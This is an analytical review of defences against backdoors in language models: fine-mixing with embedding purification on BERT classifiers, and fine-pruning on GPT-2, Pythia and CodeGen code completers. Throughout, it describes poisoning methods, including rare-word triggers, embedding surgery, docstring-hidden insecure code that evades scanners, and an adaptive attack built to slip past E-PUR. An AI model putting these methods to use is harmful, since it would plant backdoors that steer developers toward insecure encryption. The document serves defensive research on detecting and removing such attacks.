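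The first definition, in which the ratio is the share of weights kept from the suspect model, fits the method and results. The search for a ratio starts at 0 and increases it until accuracy on clean data passes a preset floor. If the ratio were the pre-trained share, 0 would mean the untouched suspect model, which already passes the floor, so the search would stop before repairing anything. In the appendix, accuracy and attack success both fall as the ratio gets smaller, which also fits the first definition. On film-review sentences, the search chose ratios between 0.1 and 0.3, so 70% to 90% of the weights outside the word embeddings returned to their pre-trained values.

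### Words that moved too far

A language model represents each word (or part of a word) by a list of numbers called its embedding, which training adjusts along with the other weights. Many attacks on text models use a rare word as the trigger and work largely through its embedding. Fine-tuning on a few dozen clean sentences can't correct that embedding, because the trigger word doesn't occur in them and so its embedding gets no gradient. Fine-tuning also leaves dormant neurons in an image network unchanged, because they get no gradient from clean data either.

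Zhang and colleagues added a step for this, Embedding Purification or E-PUR, which compares each word's embedding in the suspect model with the one in the original BERT. They score every word by

$$s_i = \frac{\lVert \delta_i \rVert_2}{\log \max(f_i, 20)}$$

where $\delta_i$ is the difference between the two embeddings of word $i$, $\lVert \delta_i \rVert_2$ the length of that difference, and $f_i$ how often the word occurs in a large collection of normal text. E-PUR resets the 200 words with the highest scores to their original embeddings and leaves the rest alone.

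The logarithm comes from treating training as a random walk. An embedding takes a step each time its word appears, and its distance from the start grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. Distance divided by log frequency should then be about the same for all ordinary words. A trigger word is rare in normal text but common in the poisoned data, so its embedding moves much further than its frequency would predict. With invented numbers and natural logarithms, a word with a frequency of 100,000 that moved by 0.9 scores 0.9 / 11.5 = 0.08, and a word with a frequency of 15 that moved by 1.2 scores 1.2 / 3.0 = 0.40. In the one poisoned model whose scores Zhang and colleagues plot, the trigger word scored 0.44 and every other word scored less than 0.1.

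Resetting 100 words instead of 200 gave similar results, and accuracy dropped slightly only when more than 1,000 were reset. With E-PUR, the reserve ratio applies only to weights outside the embeddings.

### Five tasks and 64 examples

The experiments used BERT-base, the smaller of BERT's two standard sizes, on five tasks. In SST-2 (single sentences from film reviews), IMDB (whole film reviews) and Amazon (product reviews), the model classifies a text as positive or negative. In QQP, it predicts whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing, and in QNLI, whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

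Zhang and colleagues attacked the three sentiment tasks in seven ways, with either a rare word or a short, harmless-looking sentence as the trigger. Embedding poisoning changes only the trigger word's embedding, while embedding surgery starts that embedding from those of words that express sentiment. Some attacks began with a classifier already fine-tuned on clean data, and others began from what they call "scratch", which presumably means the original BERT weights. Every attack except embedding poisoning used training data that was half poisoned.

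The defender had 64 clean examples and fine-tuned for 640 steps. The minimum acceptable accuracy was 89% on SST-2, 91% on IMDB and 93% on Amazon, two to three points below a BERT trained on the full clean dataset. For QQP and QNLI it was 80%, more than ten points below. The researchers chose the reserve ratio using clean accuracy alone, with no information about the backdoor, so a real defender could do the same.

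However, a real defender would need more than 64 examples to do so, because Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy against the floor on a clean validation set. *Here's a Free Lunch* (Arora, He and colleagues, 2024) lists 872 labelled sentences in the SST-2 development set, and the accuracies Zhang and colleagues report match that number (780 correct out of 872 is the 89.45% in the results). A defender with that many labelled sentences could also train on most of them. The final accuracy figures come from the same set, so they may be slightly too high.

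### Results on the three sentiment tasks

Each cell shows accuracy and then attack success rate, averaged over the seven attacks. Of the three defences, only fine-mixing includes E-PUR here.

| Task | No defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | Fine-mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 91.70%, 100% | 91.35%, 100% | 91.14%, 100% | 89.53%, 16.64% |
| IMDB | 93.28%, 100% | 92.59%, 99.99% | 91.95%, 100% | 91.56%, 17.92% |
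| Amazon | 95.46%, 100% | 94.74%, 100% | 94.44%, 99.69% | 93.55%, 12.03% |

Fine-mixing brought the average attack success rate below 18% on all three tasks and lowered accuracy by about two points. Plain fine-tuning did not reduce the success rate, even though the attacker had poisoned much of the data. This agrees with Wu and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning disrupted backdoors in image classifiers only if the network also made many mistakes on clean data. The poisoned BERT models made hardly more mistakes than unpoisoned ones, so fine-tuning had little to correct.

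The IMDB average includes one failure, a trigger word in a model trained from scratch that still worked 66% of the time after the repair. The success rates of the other six attacks fell to between 7% and 19%. In the failed case, the defender had to keep half of the suspect weights outside the embeddings to reach the minimum accuracy.

Some of the remaining 12% to 18% attack success rate is ordinary error, because in a two-class task every mistake on a triggered text from the other class counts as a success for the attacker. The repaired SST-2 models got 10.5% of clean sentences wrong. If those mistakes fall evenly on both classes, the backdoor accounts for roughly 6 of the 16.64 points on SST-2, and by the same estimate about 9 points on IMDB and 6 on Amazon. Arora and colleagues measured the baseline directly on an unpoisoned BERT, which gave the attacker's label to 8.6% of SST-2 texts with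 rare trigger words and 3.8% of those with an inserted sentence. Their triggers and test texts differ from those in *Fine-mixing*, but their results also suggest that the remaining backdoor effect is small, though somewhat larger for trigger sentences.

Zhang and colleagues also compared fine-mixing with three filters that look for triggers in the input, on a slightly longer list of ten SST-2 attacks. Fine-mixing left an average attack success rate of 16.85%, against 52.30% for the word-deleting filter ONION, about 35% for STRIP and about 36% for RAP. ONION did better than fine-mixing on two attacks that use a rare word (about 11% against 16%), but it let through 99% of the attacks with one trigger sentence. The difference was clearest for a trigger that is a grammatical pattern rather than a particular word. All three filters left that attack's success rate above 93%, while fine-mixing reduced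 it to 22.07%. Arora and colleagues' unpoisoned BERT had a rate of 16.8% for a trigger of this type.

### Tasks that 64 examples don't teach

Results varied much more on tasks that classify pairs of texts. With 64 clean examples, attack success after fine-mixing ranged from 15% to 89% on QQP and from 22% to 86% on QNLI, even though the defender had accepted a loss of about ten points of accuracy. The worst result on each task came from a trigger sentence in a model trained from scratch, and Zhang and colleagues repeated these two cases with more clean data. The last column shows the accuracy of an original BERT, rather than the suspect model, fine-tuned on the same clean examples.

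| Task and clean examples | Reserve ratio | Accuracy after repair | Attack success after repair | Accuracy of a fresh BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP, 64 | 0.4 | 82.37% | 88.71% | 64.95% |
| QQP, 128 | 0.3 | 80.58% | 46.31% | 69.78% |
| QQP, 256 | 0.2 | 81.06% | 41.14% | 73.37% |
| QQP, 512 | 0.1 | 80.33% | 37.75% | 77.20% |
| QNLI, 64 | 0.3 | 84.29% | 86.02% | 49.95% |
| QNLI, 128 | 0.25 | 82.47% | 77.23% | 67.27% |
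| QNLI, 256 | 0.2 | 81.90% | 60.74% | 70.07% |
| QNLI, 512 | 0.1 | 80.30% | 21.85% | 75.21% |

More clean data helps because it lets the defender keep fewer of the suspect weights, as the reserve ratios show. With 64 examples, BERT learns little about these tasks from the clean data (on QNLI it does no better than chance), so most of the model's accuracy has to come from the suspect weights, which also carry the backdoor. With 512 examples, the defender can reach the same accuracy floor while keeping only a tenth of the suspect weights. By the estimate used above, ordinary errors account for about 20 points of attack success at 80% accuracy. If so, the backdoor was almost gone from the QNLI model but still accounted for about 18 points on QQP.

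The defender could instead discard the suspect model and fine-tune a fresh BERT. This would be a poor choice on SST-2 with 64 examples, where the fresh BERT reaches only 76.10% accuracy, compared with 89.53% for the repaired model. On QQP with 512 examples, the fresh BERT is only three points less accurate than the repaired model and contains no backdoor from the suspect model. Fine-mixing is therefore most useful when the defender has enough clean data to repair the suspect model but too little to train a fresh one well.

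Zhang and colleagues explain why some cases are harder than others by looking at models whose weights lie between those of the original BERT and the poisoned classifier. In most cases they found a region there with high accuracy and low attack success, which mixing can reach. In a hard QNLI case with 64 examples, attack success stayed above 70% at all the reserve ratios they tried. Some of that may come from guessing rather than the backdoor. At very low ratios the model is almost entirely the original BERT, which learned nothing useful from 64 QNLI examples, and a model that guesses may happen to give most inputs the attacker's label.

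Fine-mixing needs a minimum number of clean examples even on the easy tasks. On SST-2 with 8 or 16 clean examples, accuracy dropped sharply and the backdoor survived. *Diffusion Theory as a Scalpel* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up with the same first author, tested fine-mixing with 8 examples per class on IMDB, QQP, QNLI and a set of news articles. On BERT, the average attack success rate was 39.75% for trigger words and 52.07% for trigger sentences, with an accuracy of about 85%. On RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, the attack success rates were lower, at 18.12% and 35.97%.

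### What mixing, fine-tuning and E-PUR each contribute

Mixing alone removes the backdoor in the easy cases. With a trigger word on SST-2 and a reserve ratio of about 0.3, attack success was low with or without fine-tuning. But accuracy fell badly without fine-tuning, so that step mainly restores the mixed model's accuracy.

The next table shows the effect of E-PUR on SST-2, as attack success rates after the repair.

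| Attack | Fine-pruning | Fine-pruning with E-PUR | Fine-mixing without E-PUR | Fine-mixing with E-PUR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger word | 100% | 100% | 17.1% | 14.2% |
| Trigger word, from scratch | 100% | 100% | 33.3% | 22.8% |
| Embedding poisoning | 100% | 11.0% | 44.6% | 14.3% |
| Embedding surgery | 100% | 9.2% | 11.7% | 14.6% |
| Embedding surgery, from scratch | 100% | 14.0% | 10.4% | 13.1% |
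| Trigger sentence | 100% | 100% | 37.6% | 17.8% |
| Trigger sentence, from scratch | 100% | 100% | 20.5% | 17.8% |
| Average | 100% | 62.0% | 25.0% | 16.6% |

E-PUR accounts for about 8 of the 83 points by which the full method lowered attack success on SST-2. Most of its benefit was against embedding poisoning and one of the trigger sentences. Against embedding surgery, fine-mixing did slightly better without E-PUR, but the difference is small enough to be chance.

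### Random and selective mixing

Some weights presumably matter more to the task than others, so Zhang and colleagues also tried a selective version, which keeps the suspect weights that differ most from the original ones. It reached the accuracy floor with far fewer suspect weights, often 10% or less, but removed less of the backdoor than random mixing did. Average attack success was 25.42% on SST-2 (16.64% with random mixing), 23.67% on IMDB (17.92%) and 23.36% on Amazon (12.03%).

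Their explanation is that a defender can easily miss the narrow range of ratios at which selective mixing works. On one SST-2 attack, random mixing removed the backdoor at any ratio from 0.05 to 0.3, while selective mixing removed it only between 0.01 and 0.05. A simpler reason may be that the attacker's training also moves the weights that carry the backdoor a long way, so a rule that keeps the largest changes keeps the backdoor. With E-PUR switched off, embedding poisoning still succeeded 100% of the time after selective mixing and 44.6% of the time after random mixing. *Diffusion Theory as a Scalpel* supports this simpler reason. For the same type of attack, where the researchers knew exactly which weights the attacker had changed, 95.4% of those weights were among the 1% that had moved furthest.

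Selective mixing also did worse than random mixing against an attacker who anticipates the defence. Zhang and colleagues built an attack that keeps the trigger word's embedding close to its original value, so that E-PUR doesn't detect it and the backdoor is stored in the rest of the network. On SST-2, this attack succeeded 59.46% of the time after selective mixing and 21.85% after random mixing. On QNLI, the figures were 60.23% and 32.48%.

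*Fine-mixing* concludes that choosing weights at random makes the defence harder to evade, and draws a parallel with the pruning-aware attack of 2018. The parallel is incomplete because the paper's own attack targets E-PUR, not the mixing. An attacker who expects random mixing would try to build a backdoor that survives the loss of most of its weights, and the paper does not test this. Randomness may also not be what makes the defence work. *Diffusion Theory as a Scalpel* includes a version that moves every weight part of the way back to its original value, with no random choice. The average attack success rate was 35.89% against this version, practically the same as the 36.48% against random mixing in the same tests.

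### Is the comparison with fine-pruning fair?

In the main results, backdoor attacks still succeed almost 100% of the time on every sentiment task after fine-pruning. However, Zhang and colleagues' version of fine-pruning sets individual weights to zero according to their size, whereas the defence Liu and colleagues tested in 2018 removed the neurons least active on clean data. Because Zhang and colleagues did not use activations, the failure of their baseline is not evidence against the idea that backdoors sit in dormant neurons.

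The rule for choosing which weights to prune is unclear. In describing the set-up, Zhang and colleagues write that the weights with higher absolute values are set to zero, but they later describe fine-pruning as removing unimportant neurons or weights, which would normally be the small ones. The first description is probably a mistake, because the SST-2 models lost 20% to 30% of their weights and still reached about 91% accuracy, which seems unlikely if those had been the largest. The baseline is more generous than ordinary pruning in that the zeroed weights could change again during fine-tuning, which Zhang and colleagues found recovered more accuracy than leaving them at zero.

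The main tables also compare fine-mixing with E-PUR to fine-pruning without it, though any defender who has the original BERT weights could add E-PUR to either method. With E-PUR, fine-pruning's average on SST-2 drops from 100% to 62.0%. It then matches or beats fine-mixing against the three embedding attacks but still fails completely against the other four. Fine-mixing's average is much lower whether both methods use E-PUR (16.6% against 62.0%) or neither does (25.0% against 100%), so restoring the original weights helps more than setting weights to zero.

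The accuracy floor also matters. Zhang and colleagues lowered it in steps for a trigger-word attack on SST-2. Each cell gives accuracy, then attack success rate.

| Accuracy floor | Fine-pruning | Fine-mixing |
|---|---|---|
| 89% | 90.02%, 100% | 89.45%, 14.19% |
| 87% | 87.84%, 100% | 87.27%, 13.74% |
| 85% | 85.89%, 100% | 85.21%, 14.86% |
| 80% | 80.05%, 21.85% | 84.63%, 16.22% |

Pruning by size can remove this backdoor, but accuracy then falls by nearly ten points, to just four points above that of a fresh BERT trained on the same 64 examples. The high accuracy floors stopped the pruning too early. In the 2018 networks, pruning could go much further before accuracy fell.

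Lowering the accuracy floor does not improve fine-mixing's results further. The attack success rate even rises slightly as accuracy falls, which would be expected if the remaining successes are mostly ordinary mistakes.

The BERT experiments support the claim that returning weights to their original values works much better than deleting small weights when a defender has few clean examples and can't give up much accuracy. This is a narrower claim than the main tables suggest. The experiments don't show how the activation-based pruning of 2018 would do on the same BERT models.

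### A trustworthy copy of the original

Fine-mixing depends on the pre-trained weights being clean. Zhang and colleagues state this assumption and justify it by noting that companies such as Google and Microsoft publish the weights in official repositories. The assumption is reasonable for BERT.

If the original weights already contain the backdoor, mixing can't remove it. Every weight in the mixed model comes from one of two poisoned models, and a lower reserve ratio only brings the result closer to the poisoned original. E-PUR fails too, because it looks for embeddings that changed during fine-tuning, and this trigger's embedding may have changed very little. Even if E-PUR picked out the trigger word, it would reset that word's embedding to the poisoned original. The defender would be left with fine-tuning on a few clean examples, which had no effect on any of the sentiment backdoors. *Diffusion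 Theory as a Scalpel* resets weights to the same original values, only more selectively, and lists backdoors in the initial weights among the cases its method cannot repair. The risk is more serious for code models, because an attacker who gets bad files into their public training data poisons the models before anyone fine-tunes them.

A defender may also have no copy of the original model, or not know which version the attacker started from. *Diffusion Theory as a Scalpel* tested mixing in a different clean model of the same design and size. The substitutes were a BERT fine-tuned on financial text and a RoBERTa for legal text. On BERT, average attack success after fine-mixing was 45.91% with the original and 43.71% with the substitute. On RoBERTa, it was 27.04% with the original and 39.47% with the substitute. A similar model can therefore be enough, though attack success was high even with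 the original, and the substitute must itself be free of the backdoor.

Arora and colleagues weakened the assumption further by averaging the weights of several models fine-tuned for the same task, without any clean data or retraining. The models may all contain backdoors, as long as the backdoors differ. On SST-2, averaging a poisoned BERT with one clean model left a rare-word backdoor with an attack success rate of 59.3%. Averaging five poisoned models with one clean model reduced the rate to 12.7%, compared with 8.6% for an unpoisoned model, and accuracy stayed at 93%. Finding that many models for one task is difficult. If they all descend from the same poisoned model, they share its backdoor, and there is no reason to expect averaging to remove it.

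## Fine-pruning on two code-completion models, GPT-2 and Pythia (2021)

In 2021, Schuster and colleagues tested fine-pruning on code-completion models. Their version was closer to the 2018 method than the "fine-pruning" that Zhang and colleagues tried on BERT classifiers a year later, which ignored activations. Those classifiers had only two labels, whereas a code-completion model ranks several possible continuations, so a repair can also partly succeed, for instance by moving an insecure suggestion from first place to third. Judging such a result requires knowing where the suggestion ranked before the attack.

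### Two completers and three insecure choices

GPT-2 is a transformer with over 100 million weights that reads code as plain text. Pythia is a Microsoft design from 2019, unrelated to the later family of open language models with the same name. Svyatkovskiy, Zhao and colleagues (2019) describe it in *Pythia* as a recurrent network, which reads code one token at a time and updates a short list of numbers, its hidden state, after each one. Microsoft shipped it in IntelliCode, an extension for the VS Code editor that the company has since deactivated in favour of Copilot, according to heise online's *VS Code deactivates IntelliCode in favor of the paid Copilot*.

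Schuster and colleagues trained their own versions of GPT-2 and Pythia on 2,800 popular Python repositories. They focused on attributes, the names that follow a dot, such as `listdir` in `os.listdir`. A separate program lists the attributes that could come next, and the code-completion model ranks them.

The attacks promoted three insecure choices. The first was ECB, an encryption mode that reveals patterns in the original text. The second was version 3 of the network encryption protocol SSL, which has a flaw that lets an eavesdropper steal web logins. Python's name for it, `PROTOCOL_SSLv3`, looks much like the safe and common `PROTOCOL_SSLv23`, which despite its name excludes versions 2 and 3. The third was a low iteration count in password-based encryption, where a program hashes a password many times to produce a key. Fewer than 1,000 rounds makes the password too easy to guess. The third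 attack applies only to GPT-2, because Pythia predicts only attributes, not numbers.

The researchers used model poisoning and data poisoning. They aimed some attacks at all users and others at a single repository, whose files share distinctive text, such as an author line or the name of an imported module.

In their conference slides, Schuster and colleagues write that these attacks are not backdoors, because the attacker doesn't have to change the programmer's input. In work on fine-pruning, "backdoor" usually has a broader meaning.

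### Pruning four fifths of the last layer

Schuster and colleagues removed the 80% of neurons in GPT-2's last layer that had the smallest activations, then fine-tuned the model on held-out clean code. They published results for the encryption and SSL attacks on both completers, but not for the iteration-count attack.

The researchers say they followed the original implementation, but they fixed the share to prune in advance, at 80%, whereas Liu and colleagues (2018) kept pruning until accuracy fell below a limit. That share is near the top of the range at which the 2018 backdoors collapsed (68% to 82%), but the same range may not suit a language model.

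The other difference is that the last layers of GPT-2 and Pythia output negative as well as positive numbers, and a strongly negative output can affect the result as much as a strongly positive one. In the 2018 networks, the ReLU function made every activation zero or positive, so a small value meant a dormant neuron. *You Autocomplete Me* doesn't specify whether "smallest" means closest to zero or most negative. Neurons in these layers also rarely output exactly zero, so clean data gives them some gradient and fine-tuning can change them. Fine-tuning alone may therefore have produced much of the defence's effect, but the researchers did not test it without pruning.

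### Results for attacks on all users

Schuster and colleagues inserted lines that call for a security choice into 1,500 test files. They recorded how often the insecure option came first, how often it was among the first five, and the average probability the completer assigned to it (the confidence). The first two measures correspond roughly to attack@1 and attack@5. The table below combines their results for the clean, poisoned and fine-pruned completers, and each cell gives the three percentages in that order.

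| Completer, insecure choice and attack | Ranked first | Among the first five | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ECB, model poisoning | 0.0 → 100.0 → 0.0 | 100.0 → 100.0 → 0.0 | 7.8 → 100.0 → 0.0 |
| GPT-2, ECB, data poisoning | 0.0 → 100.0 → 0.0 | 100.0 → 100.0 → 93.6 | 7.8 → 88.2 → 0.2 |
| GPT-2, SSLv3, model poisoning | 2.2 → 93.0 → 0.1 | 91.2 → 97.7 → 52.7 | 21.4 → 91.5 → 2.1 |
| GPT-2, SSLv3, data poisoning | 2.2 → 90.5 → 0.1 | 91.2 → 100.0 → 61.5 | 21.4 → 60.9 → 1.3 |
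| Pythia, ECB, model poisoning | 0.0 → 0.1 → 0.2 | 72.8 → 100.0 → 100.0 | 0.0 → 0.4 → 2.4 |
| Pythia, ECB, data poisoning | 0.0 → 0.0 → 0.5 | 72.8 → 91.8 → 97.7 | 0.0 → 0.0 → 4.9 |
| Pythia, SSLv3, model poisoning | 0.0 → 92.7 → 37.7 | 4.2 → 99.9 → 99.5 | 0.0 → 87.6 → 33.7 |
| Pythia, SSLv3, data poisoning | 0.0 → 39.5 → 7.3 | 4.2 → 93.4 → 69.9 | 0.0 → 36.9 → 9.3 |

In all four cases on GPT-2, fine-pruning almost completely stopped the model from ranking the insecure option first. On Pythia, the SSL backdoor survived. After model poisoning and fine-pruning, SSLv3 was still the first suggestion in 37.7% of cases, while the clean Pythia never ranked it first. The encryption attack had little effect on Pythia even before fine-pruning, so it provides little evidence about the defence.

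Schuster and colleagues write that fine-pruning "appears to be effective against model poisoning". This matches the results for GPT-2 but not for Pythia. After fine-pruning, Pythia's SSL backdoor kept about two fifths of its strength if it came from model poisoning and about a fifth if it came from data poisoning.

### What the clean completers already suggested

In the middle column, the data-poisoned GPT-2 still listed ECB among its first five suggestions 93.6% of the time after the repair. This is weak evidence that the poisoning survived, because the clean GPT-2 had listed it every time. Programmers do use ECB, and there are few other options to fill the list. The top-five lists that Schuster and colleagues print for two of their example files contain only six different entries between them, one of which, `block_size`, isn't an encryption mode. If those six were the only candidates, even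 a random order would put ECB among the first five in 83% of cases.

This also explains how two repaired GPT-2 models can have almost the same confidence in ECB, 0.0% and 0.2%, but top-five rates of 0% and 93.6%. A tiny change in probability can move an option from fifth place to sixth. For ECB, the first-place rate and the confidence measure the backdoor much better than the top-five rate does.

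The clean Pythia model listed SSLv3 in its top five suggestions only 4.2% of the time, so the rates of 99.5% and 69.9% after the repair can't be ordinary behaviour.

The repaired GPT-2 models were also less likely to suggest the insecure options than the clean GPT-2. The clean model gave SSLv3 a confidence of 21.4%, and the repaired models gave it 2.1% and 1.3%. This drop is good for programmers whatever its cause, but removing a backdoor should only return the model to its earlier behaviour, so something else must have lowered the confidence further. The clean code used for fine-tuning may have contained few insecure choices, or the pruning may have damaged what GPT-2 had learned about less common options. Fine-pruning an unpoisoned GPT-2 would have helped to separate these effects from the removal of the backdoor, but the researchers don't report doing so.

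### Attacks on a single repository

The attacks on single repositories can partly substitute for that test. If a backdoor survived, the insecure option would be more common in the targeted repository than elsewhere, whereas general damage from pruning should affect all files about equally. The next table shows the results after fine-pruning, along with the first-place rate before it.

| Completer, insecure choice and attack | Ranked first in targeted files, before repair | Ranked first in targeted files, after | Ranked first in other files, after | Among first five in targeted files, after | Among first five in other files, after |
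|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ECB, model poisoning | 73.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 72.4% | 72.1% |
| GPT-2, ECB, data poisoning | 49.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 89.9% | 95.4% |
| GPT-2, SSLv3, model poisoning | 69.6% | 3.3% | 3.9% | 34.3% | 38.9% |
| GPT-2, SSLv3, data poisoning | 46.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 30.2% | 27.3% |
| Pythia, ECB, model poisoning | 27.3% | 6.2% | 0.5% | 99.9% | 84.5% |
| Pythia, ECB, data poisoning | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 68.3% | 73.2% |
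| Pythia, SSLv3, model poisoning | 58.2% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 85.3% | 3.7% |
| Pythia, SSLv3, data poisoning | 96.7% | 33.3% | 1.3% | 70.6% | 10.0% |

In the repaired GPT-2 models, results for the targeted repositories no longer differ noticeably from those for other repositories. This is better evidence that the backdoor is gone than the low rates alone, because it doesn't depend on how pruning affected GPT-2 in general.

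In one GPT-2 result, fine-pruning also reversed a side effect of the attack. To confine the backdoor to one repository, the attacker trains the completer to prefer the secure option everywhere else. In the SSL case with model poisoning, this reduced how often the completer ranked SSLv3 first in other files from 3.0% to 0.8%. After fine-pruning, the rate was 3.9%, close to the clean model's.

After fine-pruning, Pythia with the SSL backdoor still ranks SSLv3 first in about a third of targeted cases and almost never in other files. The gap for ECB after model poisoning is smaller. ECB's top-five rates in targeted and other files differ by about 15 percentage points, but they differed by nearly 16 on the clean Pythia. Only the first-place rates, 6.2% in targeted files and 0.5% in others, suggest that some of the backdoor remains.

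These averages cover only ten repositories for model poisoning and three per insecure choice for data poisoning. The 33.3% in the last row could mean that the backdoor survived intact in one repository out of three and disappeared from the other two.

### A network with eight hidden units

Schuster and colleagues don't explain why the defence worked so much less well on Pythia. Part of the reason may be that their version of Pythia was small. Each of its two recurrent layers had only eight hidden units, whereas Svyatkovskiy and colleagues had found that 100 per layer worked well. The small GPT-2 has 768 units in its last layer.

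A layer of 768 neurons plausibly has spare ones that could hold a backdoor, but in a layer of eight, each neuron probably contributes to many different predictions, including the insecure one. If so, pruning by activity can't separate the backdoor from ordinary behaviour. The pruning-aware attack of 2018 created this overlap deliberately, while here it may have arisen simply because the network was so small.

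*You Autocomplete Me* describes the pruning step only for GPT-2, so it's unclear which of Pythia's neurons the researchers removed. If they pruned the layer with eight units, removing 80% would leave one or two, which seems hard to reconcile with the repaired Pythia's accuracy of about 82%. They may instead have pruned the next layer, a linear one that expands the eight numbers into 512. About 100 numbers would then remain, generally enough to carry everything the original eight contained, so pruning would remove very little of the backdoor. Either way, the Pythia results are weak evidence about how fine-pruning would do on a large recurrent network, and even weaker evidence about transformers.

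### How much accuracy a completer can lose

In their abstract, Schuster and colleagues call the existing defences "largely ineffective". Apart from fine-pruning, they tested two defences that look for poisoned training files by their effect on the model's activations. The description is fair for these two, because they flagged between 18% and 90% of the clean files as poisoned. Schuster and colleagues object to fine-pruning mainly because it makes the model less accurate. The next table gives top-five accuracy (how often the first five suggestions include the developer's own choice), with a range where the four attacks of each kind produced different results.

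| Completer and attack | Clean | Poisoned | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, model poisoning | 92.7% | 91.4% to 91.8% | 90.2% to 90.4% |
| GPT-2, data poisoning | 92.7% | 92.6% to 92.8% | 90.3% to 90.5% |
| Pythia, model poisoning | 88.5% | 86.5% to 88.1% | 82.1% to 82.4% |
| Pythia, data poisoning | 88.5% | 88.6% to 88.7% | 81.6% |

The repaired GPT-2 models lost a little over 2 points of accuracy compared with the clean completers, and the repaired Pythia models lost 6 to 7. Schuster and colleagues consider even the smaller loss significant for a completer, and note that it is about three times the average loss from model poisoning on GPT-2. They add that the loss is inherent in the defence, whereas an attacker can avoid losing accuracy by retraining from scratch.

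An experiment at Facebook supports them on the first point. In *Improving Code Autocompletion with Transfer Learning*, Zhou, Kim and colleagues (2021) gave each of two GPT-2 completers to about 3,900 developers. One ranked the right suggestion first 41.9% of the time and the other 39.7%, and developers with the more accurate one accepted 3.9% more suggestions per day. A difference of about 2 percentage points can therefore affect how much people use a completer. The comparison is loose because Schuster and colleagues did not report first-place accuracy for the repaired models.

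Pythia's developers, Svyatkovskiy and colleagues, were more tolerant of small losses in accuracy. They shrank the model from 152 to 38 megabytes by storing its weights less precisely, and called the resulting drop in top-five accuracy, from 92% to 89%, acceptable. By that standard, it is also acceptable to lose a little over 2 points to remove a backdoor that made GPT-2 recommend ECB every time. The repaired GPT-2 was still more accurate than the clean Pythia.

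The loss on Pythia is harder to justify. In Microsoft's tests, Pythia was 92% accurate, against 83% for an older statistical method that counts which calls follow one another. A loss of 6 to 7 points would cancel most of that advantage, although the loss and the advantage were measured on different test data. In the SSL case, a defender who accepted this loss would still have a backdoored model.

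The comparison with the attacker's own loss matters less, because it doesn't help decide whether the repair is worthwhile. A more important point is that the defender has to accept the loss on every suspect model, including unpoisoned ones. Whether 2 points is too much therefore depends on how likely poisoning is and how much harm an insecure suggestion would do, and these experiments measure neither.

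The claim that the loss is inherent goes beyond the evidence. The repaired models ended up at nearly the same accuracy whatever the attack, which suggests that the pruning and the clean data limited it. The researchers tried only one pruning level, and accuracy might have been higher with less pruning or more clean code. In 2018, fine-tuning restored nearly all the accuracy lost to pruning. Later tests on code models gave conflicting results. Aghakhani and colleagues found that fine-pruning harmed CodeGen's general performance, while in *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* (2024) fine-tuning on 3 gigabytes of clean code brought the pruned models back to their earlier level or slightly above it. Collecting that much clean code is demanding. The 2021 code-completion models took only 12 to 15 hours to train on a single graphics card, so a defender with enough trustworthy code could have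 trained a clean one from scratch.

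## Fine-pruning on CodeGen poisoned through comments and docstrings (2024)

The 2021 attacks made GPT-2 and Pythia promote a single insecure name or number, which appeared openly in the poisoned files. Aghakhani and colleagues attacked CodeGen, the Salesforce transformer that writes whole lines and functions, using poisoned files that look harmless to security scanners. They presented this work, including a test of fine-pruning, at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2024.

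Aghakhani described an earlier version of the attacks in his 2023 doctoral dissertation, *Machine Learning and Security in Adversarial Settings*, but did not test fine-pruning. He expected the defence to harm a model that writes lines of code more than it had harmed the 2021 completers.

### Insecure code that scanners skip

A company that trains on public code can first check it with a static analysis tool, which looks for known security flaws without running the code. The three attacks differ in how much of the insecure code such a tool can find.

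SIMPLE, the 2021 method of Schuster and colleagues, puts the insecure line into the poisoned files as working code. Aghakhani and colleagues ran Semgrep, a static analysis tool, with a rule for one of the four security flaws they studied, and it found every file poisoned with SIMPLE for that flaw.

COVERT puts the same code into docstrings, blocks of text that document a Python program and have no effect when it runs. Scanners usually ignore docstrings and comments for that reason, but a language model learns from all the text in a file and later writes the insecure line as real code.

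A defender who knew the insecure line could still find the COVERT files by searching for it. That doesn't work against TROJANPUZZLE, the attack that gave the paper its name, because every poisoned file leaves out part of the line. The model learns to fill in the missing part with a word from elsewhere in the programmer's file.

Moving the code into docstrings barely reduced the attack's success. Attack@10 averaged 41.25% for COVERT and 41.88% for SIMPLE across the four flaws and three lengths of training. TROJANPUZZLE reached only 20.42%, presumably because a gap-filling rule is harder to learn than a fixed line.

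Fine-pruning works on the finished model, so how well the attacker hid the code makes no difference to it. The attacker here can only add files to the training data, and so can't carry out the pruning-aware attack of 2018.

### Pruning across twenty layers

In 2018, Liu and colleagues had pruned the last convolutional layer of each network, but CodeGen has no convolutional layers. Aghakhani and colleagues instead pruned feed-forward neurons in all 20 of the model's layers. Each layer has 4,096 of these neurons, which made 81,920 candidates for pruning. The 2021 test had removed a fixed 80% of GPT-2's last layer. For CodeGen, Aghakhani and colleagues returned to the 2018 rule of removing the least active neurons first until the model's performance on clean data dropped.

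The 2018 procedure tests the network after removing each neuron, which would have meant more than 3,000 tests of a large model to remove 4% of its neurons. Aghakhani and colleagues removed 82 neurons (0.1%) at a time. Performance first dropped markedly at 4% (3,280 neurons), after 40 steps. They continued in steps of 1% up to 10% and saw another marked drop at 8% (about 6,550 neurons). They then fine-tuned the versions with 4% and 8% of neurons removed for up to ten epochs (passes through the data) on 10,000 clean Python files that the model had not seen before.

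If the 3,280 neurons were spread evenly, each layer lost about 164 of its 4,096. The 2018 networks could lose far more, but this is close to the limit for the image transformer in *DF-LoGiT*, possibly because transformers have fewer idle neurons.

Pruning also stopped after only a small loss of performance. Removing 4% of the neurons lowered CodeGen's pass@50 on HumanEval by about half a point, whereas Liu and colleagues had accepted a loss of 4 points of accuracy. The two measures aren't equivalent, but a defender willing to lose more performance could have pruned further. The experiment doesn't show how well fine-pruning would work on CodeGen with 20% or 50% of the neurons removed.

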